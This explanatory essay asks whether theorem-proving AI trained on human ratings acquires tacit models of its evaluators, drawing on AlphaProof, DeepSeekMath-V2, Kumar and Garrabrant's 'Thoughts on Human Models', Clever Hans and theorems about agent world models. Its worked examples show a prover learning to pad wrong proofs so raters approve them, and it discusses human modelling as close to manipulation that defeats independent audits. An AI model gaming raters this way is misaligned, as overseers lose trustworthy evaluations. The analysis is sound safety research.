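# Human feedback and human-generated data as sources of human models in domain-restricted AI

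## Why some AI designs try to leave people out

Developers want a domain-restricted AI system to be competent in a single subject, such as mathematical proof or protein structure, and to know little about people. Chatbots, by contrast, learn a great deal about what people want, what they find convincing and where they make mistakes, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust them until people like the answers. Some AI safety researchers consider this knowledge hazardous because a system that can predict what people will believe is better equipped to mislead them. They would like powerful systems that work on mathematics or physics and contain no *human model*, meaning anything in a system that captures how people judge, believe, choose or err.

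Leaving people out of these systems is difficult because people build them. People write the text and problems a system learns from, often score its attempts, and decide which versions to keep. A system could pick up information about people in these ways even if it has never processed a sentence about psychology. How much it picks up, and whether that amounts to a model of people, is far from settled.

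### A theorem-proving assistant

An assistant might be designed only to prove statements that a mathematician gives it. For each statement, it returns a proof or reports that it failed to find one. This task seems about as remote from human affairs as a useful task can be.

One way to build the assistant uses Lean, a computer language for mathematics with its own proof checker. A user states a theorem formally, then builds a proof with commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. For example, the state might contain the fact a = b and the goal b = a. When no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the whole proof. A language model can take the user's place. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the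 proof state and writes a tactic or a proof, and the checker determines whether that made progress.

Google DeepMind built an assistant of this type, AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is a useful example for defining training terms. AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. These parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and they are kept when training ends. The *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule that maps inputs to outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For AlphaProof, s is a proof state and a is a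 tactic. The *training loop* is the whole process that produces the weights, including the data, the rule for updating the weights, the people who run the process, and the *grader*, which is the human or automated process that assigns rewards.

AlphaProof's developers first trained its network to predict the next fragment of text across about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical writing. They then trained it to imitate some 300,000 individual steps, called tactics, from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, came last. The system tried to prove or disprove statements, Lean checked every attempt, and the update rule shifted the weights towards tactics that had worked. Each tactic took one point off a proof's score, so shorter proofs scored higher. Nobody's opinion of a proof affected its score. To get enough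 statements to practise on, the developers had another language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal ones.

But most mathematicians write proofs in prose, which Lean's kernel cannot check. Developers can use human ratings instead. Lambert describes the basic method in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, then optimise the language model by sampling its outputs and scoring them with the reward model. The reward model is a separate network that learns to predict how human raters would judge an output. Developers use it in place of the raters, who could not score as many outputs as training requires.

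Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in prose, roughly as follows. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs of contest problems, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A network called the verifier learned to predict these scores. If its answer had the right format, it received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was its prediction, so an exact match received the highest reward. A later version of the reward also used expert scores to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real. The verifier then served as the reward model for training the proof writer. By the last two rounds, an automated procedure had fully replaced the human scorers. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an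 undergraduate competition in which the best human contestant scored 90.

The theorem-proving assistant comes in two versions that do the same job. Lean grades one, which must produce something the kernel accepts. Experts grade the other through a reward model, so it must produce text that scores well on a prediction of their opinion. If the experts regularly overlook a certain kind of gap, the formula above gives the verifier full reward for overlooking it too.

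### The case against modelling people

The argument for keeping people out of the system comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI with something like the breadth of human ability. They observed that much of the research on making such systems safe has the system learn what people want from what people say, do or approve of.

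Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from their procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as giving approval or going by what looks good in the time available. This approach tends to conflate the two. In their usage, a human model captures the procedures, as would a highly accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The danger is then a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. A system that optimises for approval can end up getting it while providing little of what people would want on reflection.

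The main example is an AI that can design mass transit for a new city. Its engineers are fairly sure, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in isolation on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data to see how it performs. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

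Kumar and Garrabrant think that if a system came to produce transit designs people like without modelling people, a design's looking good is fair evidence that it is good. If the system did model people, its designs will be fitted partly to good transit and partly to human approval. The engineers then have to worry about cases where the two differ, because they have tested the designs only by their own judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an *independent audit*, a check whose errors the system has had no chance to learn.

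Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and reviewers approve every good one. If the flaws in the bad designs are unrelated to what reviewers look for, the reviewers might catch nine in ten of them. An approved design is then good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers look for, and its bad designs get past them eight times in ten. The probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent, although the approved designs look no different to the reviewers.

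Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them, meaning that knowing one tells more about the other. But some of that shared information is harmless. An excellent transit designer and a competent reviewer will often agree just because both respond to the quality of the design. Only agreement that remains after accounting for quality spoils the audit. Their comparison with exams fits this distinction better than the mutual information wording does. The more a student studies past papers instead of the material, the more the test score reflects skill at passing tests rather than knowledge of the material.

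Proponents of leaving out human models concede that doing so does not make the audit perfectly independent, because people who keep rejecting and repairing systems will drift towards ones that fool them. They expect this pressure from outside training to be weaker than pressure inside it.

The two theorem provers differ in how independently their proofs can be checked. A mathematician who doubts a proof from the Lean-graded assistant can rerun the kernel, whose checks don't rely on human opinions that the assistant could exploit. For the prose prover, Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts assess the best competition proofs, but such experts had also supplied the scores used to first train the verifier. Nothing suggests that the experts were wrong about those proofs. Still, a blind spot common to mathematicians could have affected both the training scores and the final assessment, in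 which case the assessment would not have revealed it.

The other main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is that modelling humans makes implementation bugs more dangerous. Even with a correct theory of safe AI, developers may well build something slightly different from the design they intended, so they want similar designs to be safe too. According to the post, however, "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A good psychological model lets a system infer what mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to what it does. The system can use the same predictions to serve people honestly or to manipulate them. The prover has no such model and would have to acquire one before it could manipulate anyone.

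This is an intuition about distance, which Kumar and Garrabrant offer no way to measure. Garrabrant later put more weight on a different sense of "close", which concerns how easily an overseer can tell two systems apart. An overseer may be able to tell a system that thinks about physics from one that thinks about people, but it looks much harder to tell a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that does so to manipulate them. On that view, a restricted system is attractive because its developers can treat any sign of human modelling as an alarm.

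Kumar and Garrabrant also list other reasons. A bug that flipped the sign of a system's objective, making it pursue the opposite of what its designers meant, would do less harm if the objective concerned puzzles rather than human welfare. A system that accurately encodes human values and pursues them gives hostile parties something to threaten. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses as "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also develop parts that pursue goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant consider the added risk small. The last two worries apply only to a model detailed enough to resemble a person. A prover that has learned the marking habits of a few mathematicians is far from that, so the argument for restricted systems depends on the audit and the closeness to manipulation.

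### What gets in anyway

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case as decisive, but they conclude that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. They compare the choice to a configuration bit that developers should set early. This assumes that developers can avoid modelling people entirely.

Their own discussion of the difficulties gives some reason for doubt. They mention theorem proving as a well-specified task that is independent of people, then ask how anyone could use a solution to it to create a better future without bringing human values back in. (Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, has made the related point that any useful system needs some information about what people want.) They also admit that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. Transit is an obvious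 case, because the passengers are people. Abstract puzzles also contain information about whoever designed them, and more of it if the designers tuned the puzzles to represent problems that people care about.

AlphaProof shows how ordinary such leaks can be. People wrote the million problems, as well as the Mathlib proofs that the network first learned to imitate. The grading also reflects its designers' preferences. Lean accepts a valid proof whatever its length, but Hubert and colleagues wanted short proofs, so they subtracted one point per tactic. None of this amounts to a theory of human psychology, but it is information about people in a system whose task doesn't involve them.

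MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) raises the same difficulty for science more broadly while discussing a narrow medical AI, which is related to STEM AI proposals. MIRI would prefer that nobody attempt the project, but would advise anyone who did against training a biology-only or physics-only system directly on current research papers, because papers "shadow lots of facts about the human authors".

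A leak of information is not yet a model. The stronger claim is that ordinary training can turn the leak into a model without anyone intending it. Suppose the experts who score prose proofs are slightly more generous when a proof opens with a confident outline. Proofs that open that way score slightly higher, the update rule makes them slightly more common, and after enough rounds the assistant nearly always writes them. Training has fitted the assistant to a habit of its graders, but the assistant may be unable to report the habit, or even to represent that it has graders. A model that shows in what a system does but that the system cannot state is a *tacit model*. According to this claim, selection pressure, the tendency of training to keep some behaviours and drop others, is enough to produce one.

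The pressure could act through three channels. Ratings reward whatever the raters respond to, including their mistakes. A system that learns to reproduce human-written data also picks up the habits and interests of its writers. Developers choosing among candidate systems favour the versions whose results they like, even when no person scored any outputs during training.

If a restricted design cannot avoid acquiring a model of people through these channels, it matters where that model is stored. It might be in the weights of the finished assistant, and so be present wherever the assistant is used. Or it might stay in the training loop, in the reward model and the habits of the people running the process, and leave the assistant with a style of proof but nothing that one could call knowledge of people. Developers can throw away a reward model when training ends, but they do not always keep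 it separate from the assistant. Shao and colleagues, for example, started their proof writer from the weights of the verifier, the network that had learned to predict what experts would say.

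## What counts as a tacit model of an evaluator

An *evaluator* is any person whose judgement affects which behaviour, or which system, survives training. Whether Shao and colleagues' proof writer contains a model of the experts whose scores shaped it depends on how strictly we define "model". The most lenient definition requires only that a system's outputs carry some trace of who its evaluators were, while the strictest requires that the system be able to describe them. Five conditions cover this range, roughly from weakest to strongest.

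| Condition | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Among outputs of equal quality, the outputs still vary with facts about the evaluator | Measure the statistical dependence |
| Fit | The behaviour suits this evaluator's tastes better than someone else's | Change the evaluator |
| Recoverability | An outsider can work out the evaluator's tastes from the behaviour | Reconstruct the tastes and predict new judgements |
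| Internal use | Something inside the system tracks the evaluator and affects what the system does | Read the variable with a probe, then alter it |
| Statement | The system can say what it knows about the evaluator | Ask it |

### Testing for each condition

A measure of correlation has to control for quality, because we learn nothing about particular mathematicians from their agreement about which proofs are good. The relevant quantity is *evaluator-specific information*, the part of a judgement that still depends on who judged once the output's true quality is known. If Y is the outputs, E is facts about the evaluator and Q is quality, the condition is I(Y; E | Q) > 0, meaning that seeing an output helps one guess something about the evaluator even after accounting for how good the output is.

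An assistant needs very little to count as having a tacit model of its evaluators. Suppose two groups of experts mark proofs and both demand rigour, but one group also likes a confident outline at the start. An assistant trained on that group's marks opens 80 per cent of its proofs with an outline, while a second assistant, trained on the other group's marks, does so in 30 per cent. Their proofs are equally rigorous. If a proof is equally likely to have come from either assistant, an outline raises the probability that the first assistant wrote it from 50 to 73 per cent. Ten proofs from the same assistant, eight of them with outlines, raise that probability above 99 per cent.

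*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure of this kind for language-processing networks: how much a network's internal activity reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. The same subtraction would work here, with proof quality as the baseline and the grader's identity as the thing to predict. It requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the graders. Lean's kernel provides one for validity, but such a measure is hard to find for prose proofs.

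A correlation between a system's behaviour and its evaluators need not give the system any advantage. An assistant might name its variables the way its graders' textbooks do, although the graders don't care about variable names. Fit requires that the behaviour suit the evaluator's tastes. One can test for fit by having two groups of experts each train an assistant and then mark both assistants. If each group prefers the assistant it trained, a difference in quality can't explain both preferences.

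Recoverability concerns what an outsider could learn from the assistant's proofs alone. The outsider looks for a scoring rule that the assistant's choices come close to maximising, then uses it to predict how the original experts will mark proofs that the assistant didn't write. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning when the rule is a reward function. The reconstruction succeeds if it predicts the marks better than the proofs' quality alone does. A rule that fits the assistant's choices can still fail, because different tastes can produce the same behaviour. For example, an assistant that always writes an outline would suit both graders who love outlines and graders who merely dislike abrupt openings.

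Testing for internal use requires examining the network's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a quantity off that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, as both *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) point out. The latter also notes that ordinary probes find concepts, such as "cat", rather than whole propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". In the prover's case, a probe could therefore detect an outline without detecting that graders reward outlines.

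Researchers therefore follow the probe with an intervention. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activity whether each square was black, white or blank. When researchers edited the activity that encoded a square, the network's output changed to fit the edited board, which is strong evidence that the network was using that information.

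The extra step matters in practice. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on a language task and found that only a few locations stored the relevant information in a way that affected the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021), discussed in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removed properties from a network's activity and measured how its behaviour changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. They also removed the same number of random directions, to check that the damage came from losing the property and not from the removal itself. A test of the prover would need the same control.

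Internal use, as defined here, requires only that a system's activity carries information about a property and that the system uses that information for its task. Some philosophers also require that the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out this requirement as the last of Harding's three criteria for representing a property, but rejects it because the same representation can support success or failure depending on the algorithm around it. Mistakes are still useful evidence about what a variable tracks, as the case of a horse shows.

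### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent about four years teaching arithmetic to a horse named Hans. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), describes the lessons and the investigation that followed. Von Osten set up one wooden pin, ordered the horse to raise its foot, said "one" and guided the foot by hand so that it tapped once. He went on to two pins, then three, and rewarded Hans with bread and carrots. For addition, he stood five pins in a row and covered three with a cloth. Hans tapped twice and von Osten said "two". Then he lifted the cloth, Hans tapped three more times, and von Osten said "and three". For multiplication, he pushed balls into groups on a counting frame.

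By 1904 the horse Hans seemed to add fractions, tell the time, and spell using a numbered table of letters. For 2/5 + 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. About forty people got answers from him, some while his owner, von Osten, was away. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks that September and found none.

Pfungst and his colleagues at Berlin's Psychological Institute then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. They showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

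| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 tests | 0% of 12 tests |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 tests | 10% of 31 tests |

Tests with blinders showed that Hans was getting the answers by watching the questioner. He answered correctly in 89 per cent of 56 tests when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent of 35 when he could not. With the blinders on, he strained to bring the questioner into view.

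The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Questioners who expected a long count leaned further forward, and Hans tapped faster the further they leaned. Admirers had taken his faster tapping for large numbers as a sign of intelligence. The questioners did not know they were making these movements, nor did Pfungst know he was making them when he first got answers from the horse.

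Pfungst then gave the cues deliberately. In 29 of 30 tests, lowering his head was enough to start Hans tapping. When he asked for 3 + 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst then took the horse's place in the laboratory. Twenty-five people took turns standing beside him and thinking of a number, and he tapped with his hand until he saw what he took to be the final signal. All but two made the same involuntary movements, usually of less than a millimetre, and nobody worked out what he was watching.

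Pfungst had not watched the early lessons, so his account of how Hans learned the cue is a reconstruction. Von Osten bent down to watch the tapping and straightened up at the right count, and he rewarded Hans only for stopping there. The pins, balls and number words kept changing, but the movement came every time. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements shrank, until even experienced horse trainers couldn't see them. Von Osten had meant to reward correct arithmetic, but Hans learned to read his questioners' movements instead.

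### Fitting an evaluator and representing one

Hans easily meets the conditions for correlation and recoverability. An observer could infer the questioner's expectations, including mistaken ones, from Hans's taps. Von Osten once had the day of the week wrong, and Hans gave the wrong day until someone corrected von Osten. Hans's errors also reflected the questioner's state of mind. One tap too many usually meant that the questioner was concentrating too little, and one too few that the questioner was too tense.

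Changing the evaluator was more misleading, because Hans also answered correctly for Carl Schillings, who made the same head movements as von Osten. Schillings was an explorer who had arrived as a sceptic, and Hans's success with him helped persuade people that the horse could think. Changing the evaluator can reveal reliance on a cue only if the evaluators don't all give it, so it took a questioner who didn't know the answer to expose Hans. The test would also fail if all the graders overlooked the same gap in a proof.

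The blinders and the deliberate cues changed what Hans saw, since nobody could edit what went on in his brain. They show that something in him registered the questioner's movements and controlled his tapping, but not that he registered what the questioner was thinking. Hans would start to tap whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note, which was a mistake if he was tracking the questioner's wishes but not if he was tracking posture. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses errors in a similar way. When a network treats two different inputs as the same and so gives a wrong answer, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents them. Posture explains both Hans's successes and his false starts, so there is no need to credit him with a view of anyone's mind.

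A key meets fewer of the conditions. Its shape correlates with the pin heights of the lock it was made for, it opens that lock and not the neighbour's, and a locksmith can work out the pin heights from it. But the key stays the same if the owner changes the lock, so nothing in it tracks the lock.

A salesman's habit could resemble either the key or the horse. Suppose he has learned to pause before naming a price because sales went better when he did, but has never noticed the pause. If he waits two seconds with everyone, past customers have shaped the habit but it doesn't respond to the present one. If he waits longer when a customer looks doubtful, something in him tracks the customer, and a contented customer could lengthen the pause by looking doubtful. Someone who saw him only with doubtful customers couldn't tell which kind of habit he had.

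A system *fits* an evaluator to the extent that its behaviour suits that person. It *represents* the evaluator only if some part of it varies with something about the evaluator and changes the behaviour in turn. Training under graders whose tastes never change can produce fit without representation, because there is no variation to track. If the graders always prefer an outline, for example, the assistant can write one every time.

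From here on, a system has a *tacit model* of an evaluator if an outsider can recover evaluator-specific tastes or errors from its behaviour and the system cannot state them. If it also meets the internal-use condition, it represents the evaluator. Correlation alone would be too lenient a test, since a habit of naming variables would qualify. Fit alone shows that the behaviour suits someone, but not what it captures about that person. Recoverability has the odd consequence that a key has a tacit model of its lock, and anyone who finds that absurd will want to require internal use too.

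The choice matters because Kumar and Garrabrant's two main arguments rest on different assumptions. Their worry about audits doesn't require the assistant to represent its evaluators. If training has shaped bad proofs to get past experts, the experts' approval is weaker evidence even if nothing in the assistant tracks them. Their worry about manipulation depends much more on the assistant using such a representation internally. A fixed habit may mislead people, but it can't work out which loophole a particular overseer will miss.

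A prover trained on expert ratings has a tacit model if someone can recover its graders' taste for outlines from its proofs. Whether it also represents the graders remains unknown until someone finds a suitable variable inside the prover and tests the effect of altering it. AlphaProof's preference for short proofs could also count as a tacit model, though a very small one that captures only one thing its designers wanted. Theorems about when an agent must contain a model, and change-of-evaluator tests on trained systems, are relevant to how much training produces beyond such a small model.

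### Why a system's silence settles little

Asking a restricted system about people tests only whether it can describe them, so a failure to answer gives developers little reassurance that it has no tacit model of them. AlphaProof writes Lean tactics, so it couldn't describe a grader however closely training had fitted it to one. A prover that writes prose has the vocabulary to describe a grader, but training need not connect its proof-writing habits to whatever produces its answers to questions. In either case, the system's outputs could still correlate with the graders and fit their tastes, an outsider could recover those tastes, and an internal variable could track them.

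People have such gaps too. Pfungst asked people to think of one of four words and responded to each word with an arm movement in a particular direction. Some of them soon began moving their heads very slightly in the matching direction when they thought of the word. With two people who had some psychological training, he guessed the words without error in two series of tests. Although they could talk, they didn't know they had picked up the habit, and they thought his arm movements were irrelevant.

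Even when a system answers questions about its evaluators, its answers may not reflect what guides its behavior. When von Osten asked the horse Hans whether he liked Stumpf, the psychologist leading the investigation, Hans shook his head. Asked about Busch, a circus manager on the commission, he nodded. Pfungst concluded that Hans was reflecting von Osten's opinions. A system trained to please its questioners could do the same when they ask what it knows about them. A chatbot might also repeat something it has read about raters preferring long answers, even if that information doesn't affect the length of its own answers.

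## Does selection pressure alone produce such a model?

In its universal form, the claim about selection pressure is that training always produces a tacit model of the evaluators, whatever the system's subject. The argument for it has four steps:

1. An evaluator's judgement depends partly on the evaluator as well as on the quality of the output.
2. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the evaluator judges well.
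3. A system can therefore score highly only if it is sensitive to the evaluator.
4. That sensitivity is a tacit model of the evaluator.

### Judgements that depend on the judge

Premise 1 is false for Lean's kernel because its verdicts contain no information specific to an evaluator. The argument therefore barely applies to AlphaProof's reinforcement learning, except for the penalty its designers set for each tactic.

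The premise is plausible for human graders, but not every human error gives a system something to fit. If an expert hits the wrong key on one proof in twenty, some marks won't reflect quality, but nothing in the proofs predicts which ones, so the slips only add noise. The errors that matter are systematic and correlate with a feature the system can vary. A prover that can only write text, for example, can't exploit a rater's bias toward elegant diagrams.

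Any solver that writes proofs in prose can vary their length. Suppose a rater approves 90 per cent of correct proofs, 60 per cent of long wrong ones and 20 per cent of short wrong ones, perhaps because errors are harder to spot in a long proof or because long proofs look like hard work. The solver can then get more of its wrong proofs approved by making them longer.

### What training does with a rater's weakness

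Suppose the solver proves 70 per cent of its problems. On the rest, it submits a wrong proof, which is long with probability q and short otherwise. A wrong proof's chance of approval is 0.2 + 0.4q. This rises with q, so an update rule that strengthens approved behaviour will push q towards 1.

| | Short proofs when stuck | Long proofs when stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proofs that are correct | 70% | 70% |
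| Share of all proofs the rater approves | 69% | 81% |
| Share of approved proofs that are correct | 91% | 78% |

The solver has gained 12 points of approval without learning any mathematics. If it still wrote short proofs when stuck, it would have to solve 87 per cent of the problems instead of 70 to gain as much. Learning to pad a proof is probably much easier than learning to solve the extra problems.

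Premise 2 therefore looks sound here, except that training can strengthen only behaviour that the solver sometimes produces. In the simplest case, a single weight sets the log-odds of writing at length, and the average update to that weight is proportional to 0.4q(1 − q). If q starts very close to zero, the update is very small, and training may stop before the solver learns to write at length. A particular solver may therefore never find some of the rater's weaknesses.

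### One rater needs only a habit

This rater approves correct proofs at the same rate whatever their length, so the solver can write long proofs every time and doesn't have to detect when it is stuck.

The training of such a solver is sensitive to the rater, because a rater with the opposite taste would have produced a solver that writes short proofs. But if such a rater took over the marking tomorrow, the finished solver would keep writing long proofs until further training changed its weights. Premise 3 is therefore persuasive when "sensitive" describes the training, and much less so when it describes the finished system.

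The word "only" in the premise is also too strong. A solver that proves 99 per cent of its problems wins approval for 89.7 per cent of its proofs if it writes at length when stuck and 89.3 per cent if it doesn't. Fitting the rater's weakness is necessary for the highest possible score, but a competent solver can ignore it and still score almost as high.

### Two raters need a variable

We can add a second rater, who approves 90 per cent of correct proofs, 20 per cent of long wrong ones and 60 per cent of short wrong ones. Each rater marks half the proofs, and the solver can't tell who will mark which. A stuck solver then has a 40 per cent chance of approval at either length, so training favours neither. If the first rater instead marks 70 per cent of the proofs, long wrong proofs are approved 48 per cent of the time and short ones 32 per cent. The solver should then learn to write at length,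 as before, because it still can't do better than a fixed habit without knowing who will mark each proof.

If the rater's name appears at the top of each problem, a stuck solver can get 60 per cent of its proofs approved by writing long ones for the first rater and short ones for the second. To do this, it needs an internal state that varies with the name and changes the proof's length. That state meets the internal-use condition, so the solver now represents its raters, though the representation may be only a single bit.

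The price of ignoring the name follows from a lemma that Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves on the way to a set of results about what competent agents must contain. Take a choice between two actions with success rates u₁ and u₂, and let w be the probability of picking the worse one. The agent's *regret*, the fraction of the best attainable success rate that it gives up, is

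w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂).

A stuck solver's regret, the share of attainable approvals it gives up, is w × 0.4/0.6, where w is the probability that it makes the worse choice. A solver that ignores the name and writes at length with probability q makes the worse choice with probability 1 − q for the first rater and q for the second, which averages one half. Its regret is therefore one third for any q. Any solver with a regret below one third on stuck problems must be using the name.

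The selection pressure is weaker across all problems, and it decreases as the solver improves. When the solver solves 70 per cent of problems, using the name raises the approval rate from 75 to 81 per cent. When it solves 99 per cent, using the name raises the rate from 89.5 to 89.7 per cent.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related condition for agents that must do well in several situations without being told which one they are in. A near-optimal agent's memory must differ between two situations if they require incompatible actions at the same point, but it need not differ if some action is good enough in both. A correct proof is good enough for both raters, since they approve it equally often. A solver therefore has a reason to tell the raters apart only if it can't find a correct proof.

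Even a solver that uses the cue may have no model of people. Suppose one expert marks all the number theory and the other all the geometry. The subject then identifies the rater, and a system that does mathematics has to represent the subject anyway. A probe would find a representation of the subject in the solver, and editing that representation would change the length of the proofs. But if the experts swapped subjects, the trained solver would still write long proofs in number theory, because it tracks the subject, which only happened to match the rater during training. Similarly, the horse Hans would start tapping when someone merely stooped to write a note.

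### What broad competence forces an agent to contain

One bit of information about two raters is much less than a model of how people judge. Some theorems do show that, under certain assumptions, agents must contain much more than one bit.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that is given a goal and acts to achieve it. Its environment has a finite set of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions available, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth, n, is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as an optimal agent, where δ is its failure rate.

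For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, an outsider can estimate every transition probability P just by giving it goals and watching what it does. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.6 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.23 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment.

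The proof gives the agent an either-or goal. With our first rater, the solver must submit 100 long wrong proofs and declare at the start whether the rater will approve more than r of them or at most r. It succeeds if the declaration turns out to be right. When r is small, a good agent declares "more than r". As r increases, it switches to "at most r" at around 60, which reveals that the rater approves about 60% of such proofs. An agent that is less than optimal may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimated rate.

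Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half.

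But an ordinary prover never faces goals like the one about 100 wrong proofs. It hands in a proof, the rater marks it, and the exchange is over. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that agents don't need a world model if their goals must all be met immediately after their first action. They construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody can learn anything about those probabilities from its behaviour. If we treat the whole proof as one action, the prover's interaction with its rater looks much more like this case than like long-range planning. Finding the proof may take hundreds of steps, and being good at that could well require a detailed model of how proofs develop, but the rater is involved only after those steps are finished.

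Nayebi's main theorems use much weaker assumptions. The agent has to do well only on average over a set of tasks, it may act at random, and part of the environment may be hidden from it. One result covers a case like that of the two raters. If the rater's name appears only at the start of a batch, and the two raters reward opposite choices later, an agent whose memory merges the two cases must lose reward with at least one rater. An agent with low average regret therefore cannot have such a memory.

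These results show only that an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test. Nayebi shows that even perfect answers to yes-or-no bets generally reveal which outcome is likelier, but not how likely it is. Recovering the probability requires asking the agent to compare the event with lotteries at many different odds. The example with two raters tests only which length each rater is more likely to approve. The agent should behave the same way whether the first rater approves 60 per cent of long wrong proofs and 20 per cent of short ones, or 51 per cent and 50 per cent. Training might leave more detail in the weights, but doing well at the task doesn't require it.

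### Is the evaluator part of the environment?

In my 100-proof example, I treated the rater as part of the environment without saying so. Richens and colleagues define an environment as states, actions and transition probabilities, with no reward function. A rater who only marks finished proofs is most naturally seen as the reward function, so the theorem would not apply to the rater.

One can treat the rater as part of the environment, with approval as an event and "get the proof approved" as a goal. The rater's tastes then become transition probabilities, and the theorem applies if its other assumptions hold. The theorem's original version requires that the rater not get tired or change standards, and that the solver see the rater's relevant states. More importantly, the solver must be good at a range of multi-step goals involving the rater. Ordinary training on ratings doesn't meet these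 conditions. The ratings change the weights between attempts, but the policy typically doesn't receive them as an input and has no occasion to plan around them. A chatbot that sees a person's reactions over a long conversation and adjusts to them is much closer to the theorem's setting than a prover is.

Yamin and colleagues' result raises the same problem. Their situations differ in how the world responds to actions but share one measure of success. Two raters with opposite tastes are two different measures, unless one again treats approval as an event in the world.

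An older theorem looks like a better match because it covers agents whose decisions affect only their score, as in classification. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which stays near-optimal under a large enough set of changes to the process that generates its data must have learned an approximate causal model of that process, including all the variables that affect the score.

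However, the theorem assumes that the scoring function is known, and it excludes changes to that function. If the rater's taste is part of the scoring function, the theorem doesn't require the agent to learn it. One could instead count the rater's identity, mood and workload among the variables that affect the score. The theorem would then require a model of them, but only for a solver that kept doing well across many combinations of raters, moods and workloads. A solver trained on one stable panel of experts has never faced such variation, and there is no reason to expect that it could handle it.

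So these theorems can apply to an evaluator who scores only outputs, but only if the evaluator demands broader competence with people than a domain-restricted system is meant to have. The theorems are more worrying for a general assistant that deals with many people over long exchanges.

### When reward fails to teach a hidden state

All these theorems assume an agent that already does well and show what it must contain. They leave open whether training will produce such an agent. The two-rater solver would do better with a variable for the rater, but that doesn't guarantee it will acquire one.

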